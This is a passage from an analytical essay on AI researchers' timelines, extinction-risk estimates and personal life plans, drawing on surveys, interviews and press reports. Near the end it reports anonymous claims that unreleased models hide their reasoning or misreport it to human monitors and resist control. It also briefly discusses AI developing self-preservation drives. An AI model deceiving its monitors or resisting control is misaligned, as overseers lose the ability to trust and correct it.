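Krueger is the clearest named case of someone who worries about AI and has chosen not to have children, but the reports connect his worry more directly to his career. Dagens PS attributes his refusal of lucrative jobs to concern about AI, then adds that he has also chosen not to have children. According to Mint, the possibility of losing control of advanced AI as early as 2026 or 2027 has influenced major decisions in his personal and professional life. That makes a connection between his worry and his choice not to have children likely, but it doesn't show whether he would have wanted them in a world without AI.

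The member of the AI safety community who gave up on winter boots explained at more length why he doesn't expect to have children. He thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within twenty years. He had hoped to raise a family in a world similar to this one, and now thinks he probably won't. He also sees some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years, but he doesn't expect to have children there either. A simulated family in a copy of today's world would seem unreal to him if the children weren't conscious, and if they were, he thinks it would be wrong to make them grow up in a world so much worse than the one outside.

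A reader objected to his word "can't", arguing that he should have said he doesn't want a family because of AI, since he could very probably still have one. Much of their disagreement was about the forecast. She put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at around 1%, and the chance that it would kill everyone within a century of being built at around 5%. Together these imply a chance of at most 0.05%, while his estimate was over 50%, at least a thousand times higher.

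She also pointed out that about half of all children used to die before they were 15, and people still had children. I don't think this comparison settles much. Parents in earlier centuries had far less control over whether to have children, and if they had several, they could hope that some would survive, whereas no children would survive an extinction.

Others in the same discussion accepted that a child might die young but disagreed about whether to have one now. The parent of a two-year-old wrote that those two years would have been worth it even if the world ended tomorrow, and thought the child would agree. Someone else couldn't bear the idea of being helpless to protect a child, and expected caring for one to leave less time to work on preventing the disaster. Another looked forward to becoming a parent after the arrival of superintelligence, when the world might be safe.

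One participant thought it would be fine to have a child who might die at 10 or 20, but had no children because they were busy and couldn't afford much childcare. A count of childless people in the AI safety community would include this participant.

The same would happen at the labs, where many of the staff are young. Suppose 80% of engineers in their late twenties who don't expect extinction have no children. Even if all those who do expect it were childless, childlessness would be only 1.25 times as common among them. Having a child can be more informative, but only if the parent already expected AGI soon when they decided to have one. The Korineks' children, for example, were born years before ChatGPT, so their births aren't evidence of what the couple would have done if they had already held their later views.

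### When the predictions come due

One prediction in these accounts has clearly passed its date. In May 2023 Hendrycks thought language models could already write code about as well as a student near the end of a degree, and might reach the level of a junior employee later that year. That was too early, as the best models at the end of 2023 still couldn't do a junior programmer's whole job. Judging by what he told Wong two years later, he still hadn't opened a pension. But he had never based his saving on that prediction. He was worried about catastrophes over a longer period, and a delay of a year or two did little to change that worry.

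Most of the other dates are still ahead. Krueger's earliest date for losing control of AI is 2026 or 2027, and Balwit's three years end in May 2027. The elder Korinek child will be 18 in about 2033, when "Our kids aren't going to college" will be easy to check. Soares's ten years end in 2036. People often complain that forecasters move such dates when they get close. That is a fair worry, but we can't test it on most of these people yet. Someone who says "more than 50%" can also be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong.

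Reporters and podcasters could help by giving the probability along with the date. In November 2026 Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI two years earlier, discussed AI with the researcher Ege Erdil on a podcast. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces the episode by saying that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year." In the same introduction, Patel reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

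Kokotajlo could give superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving before 2029 and still think it probably won't arrive by the end of 2027. If it doesn't, a listener who remembers only "next year" will conclude that he was wrong, even though his estimate runs through the end of 2028.

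## What surveys show

No published survey seems to have asked people who work at frontier labs about their savings, careers or families. A survey would need to do this to show how common these changes are.

Conjecture, a small AI company that isn't one of the frontier labs, polled its own staff in April 2023 on when AGI would arrive and how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and got 23 answers (Conjecture, 2023). On a forum page about the results, *Conjecture internal survey*, a reader pointed out that the founder put the chance of doom at around 90% and had started the company because he expected AGI very soon. The reader argued that he would attract people who agreed with him, so his staff would give gloomy answers whether or not they were right, and that the same numbers from Facebook's AI staff would be much stronger evidence. This is a reason not to treat the answers as a forecast,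 but the poll is still good evidence of what Conjecture's staff believed. It isn't evidence of what staff believe at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, where people apply for many other reasons.

For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed graduate students and postdocs in mathematics about their research, their career plans and the job market. Young mathematicians have no shares in a lab, and most have no access to unreleased models, so they would make a useful comparison group. If they and lab staff change their plans in the same way, the cause is probably working in a threatened profession rather than anything people learn inside a lab.

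Surveys of online communities are an unreliable guide to lab staff. The forum LessWrong, the blog Astral Codex Ten and the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good) all have many members who have thought about AI for years. Suppose a survey found that 15% of LessWrong readers had stopped saving because of AI. Many readers are there because they already worried about AI. Most don't work at a lab, and those who do are probably more worried than their colleagues. Readers outside the labs also don't have the salary and shares that make a pension unimportant to some lab staff. The true figure for lab staff could be higher or lower than 15%, and the survey wouldn't show which.

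Lab staff may be underrepresented even in surveys that invite them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff of the top AI labs were 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism were 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. So lab staff were about 40% as likely to respond as other invitees, and people with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely as those without.

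An anonymous poll on a workplace app would reach lab staff more easily, and they could answer without worrying about their managers. But people who had done something dramatic would be more eager to respond. If 5% of staff had changed their plans and were twice as likely as their colleagues to respond, the poll would put the share at 9.5%.

### What the authors of AI papers expect

The largest surveys are of published researchers. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, has run one since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. They answered in December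 2024, so their forecasts predate the models released in 2025 and 2026.

AI Impacts asked about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work. The combined answers give a 50% chance of reaching it by 2042, 18 years after the survey. The equivalent date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, which was then 45 years away, 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

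That is a large change, but 2042 is still much later than the dates in most stories about changed plans. The survey is little help in judging whether lab staff expect AI sooner. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences the survey draws on. Other lab staff, such as the engineers who keep training runs going, may never have published a paper.

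Two other kinds of selection could affect the dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. People who expect little from AI research tend to leave the field or never join it. The same is true at the labs, probably more so. Nine in ten people also did not reply to the survey, so the dates could be too early or too late if those with strong views were more likely to answer.

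When researchers were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was about 18%. About a quarter put the chance at 25% or more. A lab employee could therefore give a figure of 10% without having inside knowledge. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives a figure of over 10%, which is close to the middle of the wider field, though he was talking about everyone dying within a decade and the survey question was broader.

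Someone who gives a probability of extinction when asked may not think about the risk much. Portfolio also describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that included an open question about their main concern. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The two results are compatible, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes. But people are more likely to rearrange their lives over a danger that comes to mind unprompted, so the 3% may be closer to the share who would consider doing so.

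### How wording moves the date by decades

AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable. The 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines doing every task.

These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore be possible at the same time or earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) also reports a gap in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a difference of 69 years. The two dates also moved by different amounts between 2022 and 2023, with the date for tasks coming forward by 13 years and the date for occupations by 48.

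AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the gap is so large. A plausible explanation is that "every task" makes people think of AI steadily improving, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons, priests and primary school teachers, and of all the obstacles to automating those jobs. In that case, researchers may give an early date for AI and a late one for the end of their own careers without noticing any conflict. The graduate student whose career plans puzzled Sohl-Dickstein may have been doing something similar.

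The form of the question also affects the answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late-2019 survey of people who had published at two major machine learning conferences. The researchers contacted 2,652 people, heard from 20% and used 296 responses for the forecasts. Some respondents gave the chance that human-level AI would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. Others gave the number of years until that chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In principle, both questions ask for the same distribution, but the people who gave years had timelines 57% shorter.

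If people asked for probabilities gave answers that implied a 50% chance of arrival within 40 years, people asked for years would put that date about 17 years away. In 2019, those dates would have been 2059 and 2036. Zhang and colleagues combined both groups to get 2060. A lab that asked its staff only "By what year is there a 50% chance of AGI?" would be using the version that gives earlier dates, so comparing their answers with 2060 would make the staff look more unusual than they are.

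Readers can also misunderstand what a survey question measures. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make good predictions, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) that Murphy and colleagues describe. It first reported that its experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The experts had been predicting what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, and *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose it.

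The share of the panel an expert expects to choose rapid progress can be very different from the probability she gives it. Suppose she thinks rapid progress is 40% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. When asked for the share, she could honestly answer 5%, which is her forecast for the more likely outcome, or 39%, the probability-weighted average of the two forecasts. Only the second answer is close to her probability of 40%.

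People often misreport another figure, from 2025, in the same way. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In many retellings, this became 76% of AI researchers thinking that AGI itself is unlikely or far away. The question was about the method and not the date, so someone could think that AGI needs a new idea and also expect that idea next year.

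Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results of a survey that the news site Cybernews ran in early October 2026. It covered 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Of these, 54 (52.4%) said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and 68 said AGI either already exists or will arrive within five years. These add up to 122, so at least 19 people held both views. The AAAI figure is therefore weak evidence against short timelines, even among its own respondents.

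### Whether lab staff differ from other experts

The institute's panel is the best of these surveys for learning about lab staff, because the institute deliberately recruits them and records where members work. The panel's 339 experts include 76 from industry, 20 of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia. The other experts are computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. The panel also has 60 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each round. The institute rewards accuracy, so members have less reason to exaggerate than someone talking to a reporter.

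In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks they do, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

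These dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so they make it look closer than the experts think it is. Multiplying by 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall 50% date in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

For anyone thinking about a career, however, the definition could make AI's effects seem further off. AI would have to beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and architects, and a majority of the panel would have to agree that it had. A programmer could lose her job to AI many years before that. So an expert who answers 2050 might have good reason to change her plans now, but her answer would not show that.

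The panel may also underestimate near-term progress. The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May the evaluation nonprofit METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress the experts expected by December had therefore happened before the survey closed. Lab staff who see such models before the public does could reasonably expect very capable AI sooner than the panel does.

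The institute's summary gives no separate AGI date for people in industry, but the institute compared the groups in the first three rounds, in 2025. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. *Introducing LEAP* concludes that the groups show no discernible differences, and that this casts doubt on the popular idea that AI company employees expect faster progress.

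The evidence is good for industry as a whole but weak for frontier labs. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts work at the five companies, and one of the five, Nvidia, isn't a frontier lab in the usual sense. If those 20 expected a milestone ten years earlier than everyone else, the industry average would be earlier by less than three years. With groups of this size, it is also hard to detect a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation. Comparing the 20 directly with the rest of the panel would be better, but it would reliably detect only differences of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more.

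Weighting can't fully make up for the missing lab staff. Murphy and colleagues give those who answered about double weight, which raises their share from 8% to 16% and hardly changes the overall results. Weighting works if the lab staff who answered resemble those who didn't. But people who find time for a long monthly survey about the future may well be the ones who think about it most, or whose jobs leave them the most time.

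Lab leaders do differ from the panel. They have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of the experts reject dates that early. We would most like to know whether ordinary staff are closer to their leaders or to the panel, but we can't determine that from 20 people across five companies.

Forecast dates can vary widely depending on who is surveyed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the entrants to a forecasting contest. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of the entrants expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 12 years before the AI Impacts date for nearly the same definition.

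| Survey | Who answered | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 conference authors | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 published researchers | Every task | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Same | Every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 (Portfolio) | 1,580 published researchers | Every task | 2042 |
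| AI Impacts, 2024 (Portfolio) | Same | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Epoch AI | Contest entrants, mostly junior | Every task | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Cybernews, 2026 (Playtech) | 103 researchers | Wide range of intellectual tasks | Within three to five years |

The contest entrants are probably the group in the table most like young lab staff in age and interests. But they chose to enter a contest about AI progress, and people who expect little progress have less reason to enter one. If lab staff also had a median of 2030, we still couldn't tell how much of that came from what they see at work and how much from the kind of person who applies to work at a lab.

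### What separates worried experts from the rest

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, how familiar they were with various technical terms, and when they thought humanity should build AGI. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

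The answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can switch them off if they misbehave, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. They would like AGI sooner. The other group sees AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. This group wants more caution.

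Field found that people in the first group knew less about AI safety research. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments.

The link is real but fairly weak. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation and resources. Respondents who were more familiar with the term tended to agree less that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The influence could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field's own experiment counts slightly against his explanation. He randomly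 gave each respondent one of four short texts, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article, and the warnings had no clear effect on their views. However, a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and a year spent working beside safety researchers might have more effect.

For judging stories about lab staff, the split by employer is the most useful part. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

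| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

People in industry answer much like academics, and both groups' answers differ widely from those of safety researchers, which is another reason to treat the groups separately.

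However, the groups are tiny. The percentages Field gives for each profession fit a total of 86 people, not 111, and the averages in the table are consistent with 14 people from industry and 7 safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship Field was on. The two-point gap between safety researchers and industry on catastrophic risk is still too large to be due to chance, but the 0.3-point gap between industry and academics could easily be. "Industry" here means any engineer or researcher working on AI for a company, so the 14 may include no frontier lab staff.

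The survey had no question about life plans. But the split could help explain why people who expect very capable AI equally soon make different plans, since those who expect it to be a controllable tool have little reason to fear extinction.

### From a median date to a plan

A late median can go with a substantial chance of AGI very soon. Suppose someone's median is the end of 2040, 14 years from the end of 2026, and she thinks the chance is the same each year until AGI arrives. The chance that it arrives within three years is then

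1 − 0.5^(3/14)

which is about 14%. The same calculation for other medians gives:

| Median (end of year) | Chance by end of 2029 | Chance by end of 2036 | Chance of no AGI by end of 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 41% | 82% | 0.6% |
| 2034 | 23% | 58% | 7% |
| 2040 | 14% | 39% | 23% |
| 2050 | 8% | 25% | 42% |

Grace and colleagues' combined forecast from 2023 was close to what a constant yearly chance would produce. It gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027, when a constant chance would have given 11%. The institute's panel gives the near future less weight than a constant chance would. Its experts give a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century.

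Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, gives an even wider range of dates. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

He also separates the date when AI could do the jobs from the date when it actually does half of them. He thinks there is a 25% chance that the gap is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. If the gap doesn't depend on when the AI arrives, the chance that AI does half of knowledge work by the end of 2030 is at least 25% of his 25% for 2027, or about 6%. For somebody worried about her salary, that figure is more relevant than his median for AGI and much less alarming than the 25% for 2027.

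Suppose a programmer's median estimate for AGI is 2040, but she gives it a 15% chance of arriving within three years. Without AI, she would have a 6% chance of a long spell of unemployment in those three years. If she would lose her job in half the cases where AGI arrives that early, her risk rises to about 13%. She should probably keep more cash and be more cautious about a large mortgage, even though she believes AGI is more likely than not to be over a decade away. She also still needs a pension, because she has a 23% chance of reaching 2056 without AGI, assuming constant risk. A reporter might need to know both her median and her 15% estimate to understand why she keeps extra cash and still pays into a pension.

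Her colleague could have the same median but give AGI only a 2% chance of arriving in the next three years, because he thinks it needs a breakthrough that will take a decade. By his estimate, early AGI adds one percentage point to his risk of unemployment, so he can reasonably carry on as before. If a survey asked them by what date they think AGI is 50% likely to arrive, they would give the same answer.

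A group's median leaves out even more, because it doesn't show how much the members disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A panel with a median of 2050 can therefore include people who expect AGI by 2030 and have good reason to plan for it. If 5% of the staff at a 5,000-person lab thought this way, they would barely change the median of a staff survey, but there would be 250 of them, far more than reporters have quoted.

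## What interviews with lab researchers show

Interviews can add to survey counts because an interviewer can ask each researcher what they expect and what they have done about it. So far, interviewers have asked lab researchers a lot about the future of AI but very little about how they expect their own lives to change.

Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked when AI would be able to do roughly all valuable cognitive work more cheaply than people, how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe, and what the field should do about it. He didn't ask what the experts were doing about their own lives, so his questions could not have revealed differences like the one Business Insider found when it asked two of them about money in 2026. Adam Gleave was saving more because of AI, while David Krueger was spending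 no time on retirement planning.

McLean also warns that if he reports seven people holding a view, the other ten didn't necessarily disagree, because the subject didn't come up in every interview. The same caution applies to the counts in later studies.

### Twenty-five interviews about AI that improves AI

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 25 interviews from August and September 2025. Severin Field conducted the interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field also ran the survey that split experts into those who see AI as a tool and those who see it as an agent. Seven of the 25 interviewees were research scientists at a frontier lab and four had left one. The others were nine academics (five of them PhD students), three people from other companies and two from nonprofits.

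Two earlier studies that Field and colleagues cite were smaller and narrower. In 2024, Owen, of the research group Epoch AI, asked eight researchers which parts of AI research could be automated, and when. Leibowich and two co-authors asked five researchers what would hold progress back if AI did all the research.

Field also studied AI that does AI research. If such AI became good enough, each generation could design a better one faster than the previous generation did, until the process no longer needed people. This is the "intelligence explosion" in the paper's title, and roughly what happens in *AI 2027*.

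Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger worse. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Six people raised the loss of human jobs or relevance, the worry most directly related to career decisions. Field and colleagues quote only one of the six on this, a professor, so it isn't clear whether any of them worked at a lab.

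The figure of 20 is probably higher than it would be among AI researchers in general. Field invited many of these people because they had worked on the subject, and he asked them to compare the risk with other risks late in an interview that was almost entirely about it.

Another main result depends on how Field and colleagues sorted the answers. According to their abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most advanced systems to themselves. In the body of the paper, 10 of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected this, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances.

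None of the 14 core questions asks for a date, so the few timelines in the paper were volunteered. A PhD student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways to train models within one or two years, but doubted that current language models could produce a really new idea.

One scientist at a frontier lab noted that, on METR's measure, the length of task that AI completes half the time had been doubling about every four months since 2024. The scientist assumed "for my own planning purposes" that the trend would continue, and thought that 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away. Five doublings at that rate take 20 months, so AI would reach 40-hour tasks in the spring of 2027. In spring 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 16 hours or more on the same measure, so the scientist's schedule was, if anything, too slow.

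That remark about planning is the closest anyone in the paper comes to describing a life plan, but without a follow-up question, it isn't clear what the scientist was planning. It could have been a personal decision, such as buying a house. But the scientist brought up a technical benchmark in an interview about research, so they more likely meant which experiments to run.

Field began by asking what had brought people to their research and what motivated them, and later whether they and their colleagues talked regularly about automated AI research and whether people were worried or excited. He also asked whether they had read *AI 2027*, but not whether it had changed anything in their lives. None of the core questions was about savings, housing or family, so we can't conclude from the paper that the seven lab researchers had kept their plans unchanged.

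### Who agreed to talk

Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and 25 (14%) agreed. The team found seven of them by searching the academic literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through major-conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

People are probably more willing to be interviewed about something they find important, though they may also decline for other reasons, such as lack of time or company rules about talking to outsiders. If people who rank automated AI research among the gravest risks were three times as likely to accept as everyone else, the 80% among interviewees would imply about 57% among those invited. Field and colleagues don't say how many of the 182 worked at a lab, so the seven could be a quarter of the lab researchers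 they approached or a twentieth.

Field also asked interviewees to recommend other people (snowball sampling). Asking for people who might disagree helps, but most people recommend someone they know. Some of the personal contacts came from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. A lab researcher reached this way is more likely than a randomly chosen colleague to have friends in AI safety. Interviews with ten people who know one another also provide less independent information than interviews with ten strangers.

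David Krueger's name may also have affected the answers. Field began each interview by telling the participant that Professor David Krueger of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, was supervising the research. He is almost certainly the David Krueger whose life choices the press has reported, though Mint describes him only as the executive director of Evitable, a nonprofit. So the same person was one of McLean's interviewees, a co-author of this paper and one of Business Insider's six experts. He publicly puts the chance of extinction above 50%, and a participant who finds such fears silly may have been more polite about them than usual.

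### The divide between labs and universities

All the current lab researchers had thought seriously about automated AI research and said people at their companies regularly discussed it. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised worries about it themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear route from existing systems to automated research. The academics more often saw major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove, and one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem.

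People on both sides had explanations for the divide. A former lab researcher attributed it to experience, because lab staff remember how weak the models were two and four years earlier and remember the arguments, later proved wrong, that progress would stop. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and a PhD student said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk ridicule. Some participants thought that the strongest believers leave universities for the labs. The more sceptical ones pointed out that labs depend on investors, so they have a reason to exaggerate.

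Lab researchers have watched the models improve, which is real evidence, though they may remember the sceptics' mistakes better than their own side's. An objection that is harder to dismiss is that people who already expect very capable AI soon move into labs. That would produce the same divide between lab researchers and academics even if the lab researchers knew nothing that academics don't.

The surveys found a much smaller gap between industry and academia, perhaps because few of their industry respondents worked at a frontier lab. But recruitment may also have widened the gap in the interviews. For example, if Field found an academic through a paper criticising the idea of an intelligence explosion and a lab researcher through a friend in AI safety, the two would differ more than typical members of their professions.

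Seven people are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if Field had picked them at random, and all seven regularly discussed the subject at work, the true share of lab researchers who do so could be as low as 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Field identified the themes in the transcripts himself, and no second person repeated the work to check the result. For the charts that compare labs with universities, Field and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude classify each person's position from the anonymised transcripts, one at a time. The example prompt in the paper included the kind of organisation the person worked for. If Claude associates academics with scepticism, it may have read an unclear answer from a professor as more sceptical than the same answer from a lab scientist. Repeating the classification without that information would show whether this mattered, but Field promised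 participants that he would delete the transcripts once the research was complete.

One lab researcher said in an interview that even colleagues who don't believe in AGI discuss these scenarios at work, because the people at the top encourage it. Someone who overheard these discussions could easily overestimate how many of the staff expect AGI soon.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In August 2025, as Field was starting his interviews, Anthropic was studying how its own employees used Claude. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and interviews with the first 53 who responded. If the company grew at a steady rate between the end of 2024 and September 2026, it had about 1,800 employees at the time, so about one in 14 took the survey and one in 34 gave an interview. Field interviewed only seven current lab researchers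 in total.

The interviewers asked people how they imagined their future roles and whether they had any strategies for adapting. These questions are closer to life plans than anything Field asked. The usual answer was that it was "hard to say" what their careers would look like in a few years. One person was optimistic in the short term but expected AI to end up doing everything and making many people irrelevant. Another felt that coming to work every day meant putting themselves out of a job. A third was very optimistic about the future of the profession but worried for junior developers.

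Some interviewees had plans for staying useful at work. One person intended to specialise further, because it takes expertise to review an AI's work properly. Others expected to spend more time getting people to agree on what to build while AI did the building. One used Claude for feedback on their leadership skills, and a team lead thought the important thing was to be very adaptable. None of the remarks Anthropic published is about savings, houses or children, and nobody describes leaving the profession because of AI.

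The engineers' answers are much less definite than the quotations in news stories. Someone who was sure that paid work would end in 2027 would have little reason to specialise. So some Anthropic engineers in the summer of 2025 either expected their careers to continue or, like Jeff Kaufman, were planning for the possibility that they would.

The main weakness is that staff were talking to their employer. Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, includes questions about the respondent's name, team and start date. Anthropic acknowledges that people may have been too positive about Claude because their answers weren't anonymous. They may also have been guarded about their career plans. An engineer who planned to resign after the next tender offer would be unwise to mention it to an in-house researcher. One who had stopped saving because he expected extinction might worry that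 a manager would hear about it.

The survey sample probably leans towards people with strong views about Claude, for or against, who Anthropic suspects were more likely to respond. Anthropic got 68 of the responses from posts on its internal messaging channels and the other 64 from direct messages to 207 people in 20 teams, 31% of whom replied. It describes the answers about careers with words such as "many" and "some" and gives no figures for them.

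Anthropic also chose which remarks to publish, and it sells Claude to companies that employ programmers. An engineer's fear that Claude will replace him can make the product look good to those customers. But a company that wanted only an advertisement would probably have left out the staff who felt their skills fading, and the programmer with 25 years' experience who said it was "the end of an era". The negative remarks are therefore fairly good evidence that some staff had these worries, though poor evidence of how many did.

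The survey also asked staff what share of their work would involve Claude in 12 months and how much of it they could hand over completely. Unfortunately, Anthropic left the answers out of its published results. The forecast period ended in August 2026, so comparing the answers with what happened would have shown whether lab staff tend to expect too much or too little of AI.

The interviews are also getting old. Claude Opus 4 was among Anthropic's best models in August 2025, and by the estimate above, at least two thirds of the company's staff in September 2026 had joined after the interviews.

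Press coverage made the staff sound more certain than they were. The headline of Shibu (2025), *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, quotes an engineer as saying, "I'm Coming to Work to Put Myself Out of a Job". It omits the engineer's opening words, "It kind of feels like", and presents one person's mixed feelings as alarm among Anthropic's engineers in general.

### A question asked in passing

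The computer scientist David Duvenaud has asked lab staff more directly about life after AGI. He told Canada's parliament, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, that he had asked engineers and others at "the company" (presumably Anthropic, where he used to work) what they would do once they had succeeded and no longer had jobs. Some said they would click "accept suggestion" all day, and others said they would take a much-needed holiday. He concluded that no one had really thought it through.

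These answers sound like jokes, and Duvenaud was repeating them from memory to make a point about the lack of a plan for society. An engineer with a careful plan for his family might not describe it to a colleague who asked in passing. Still, Duvenaud's experience resembles Sohl-Dickstein's with the graduate student who expected AGI in three years and was planning an academic career. People can work on AGI without thinking through what it would mean for their own lives.

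### What anonymous sources add

The Axios report of November 2026 is much darker. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, describes unreleased models that are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. According to the sources, the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders believe researchers can fix this, while others think the companies should stop training new models entirely. Employees also told Mills they fear executives will put profits ahead of safety.

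Field's interviewees partly foresaw this debate 14 months earlier. Half of those with a clear view expected labs to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, mostly for commercial reasons. They mentioned the risk of helping competitors in 12 interviews and the shortage of computing power in ten. Mills's sources are worried about safety, which Field's interviewees raised in this context in only six interviews, when they mentioned security and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

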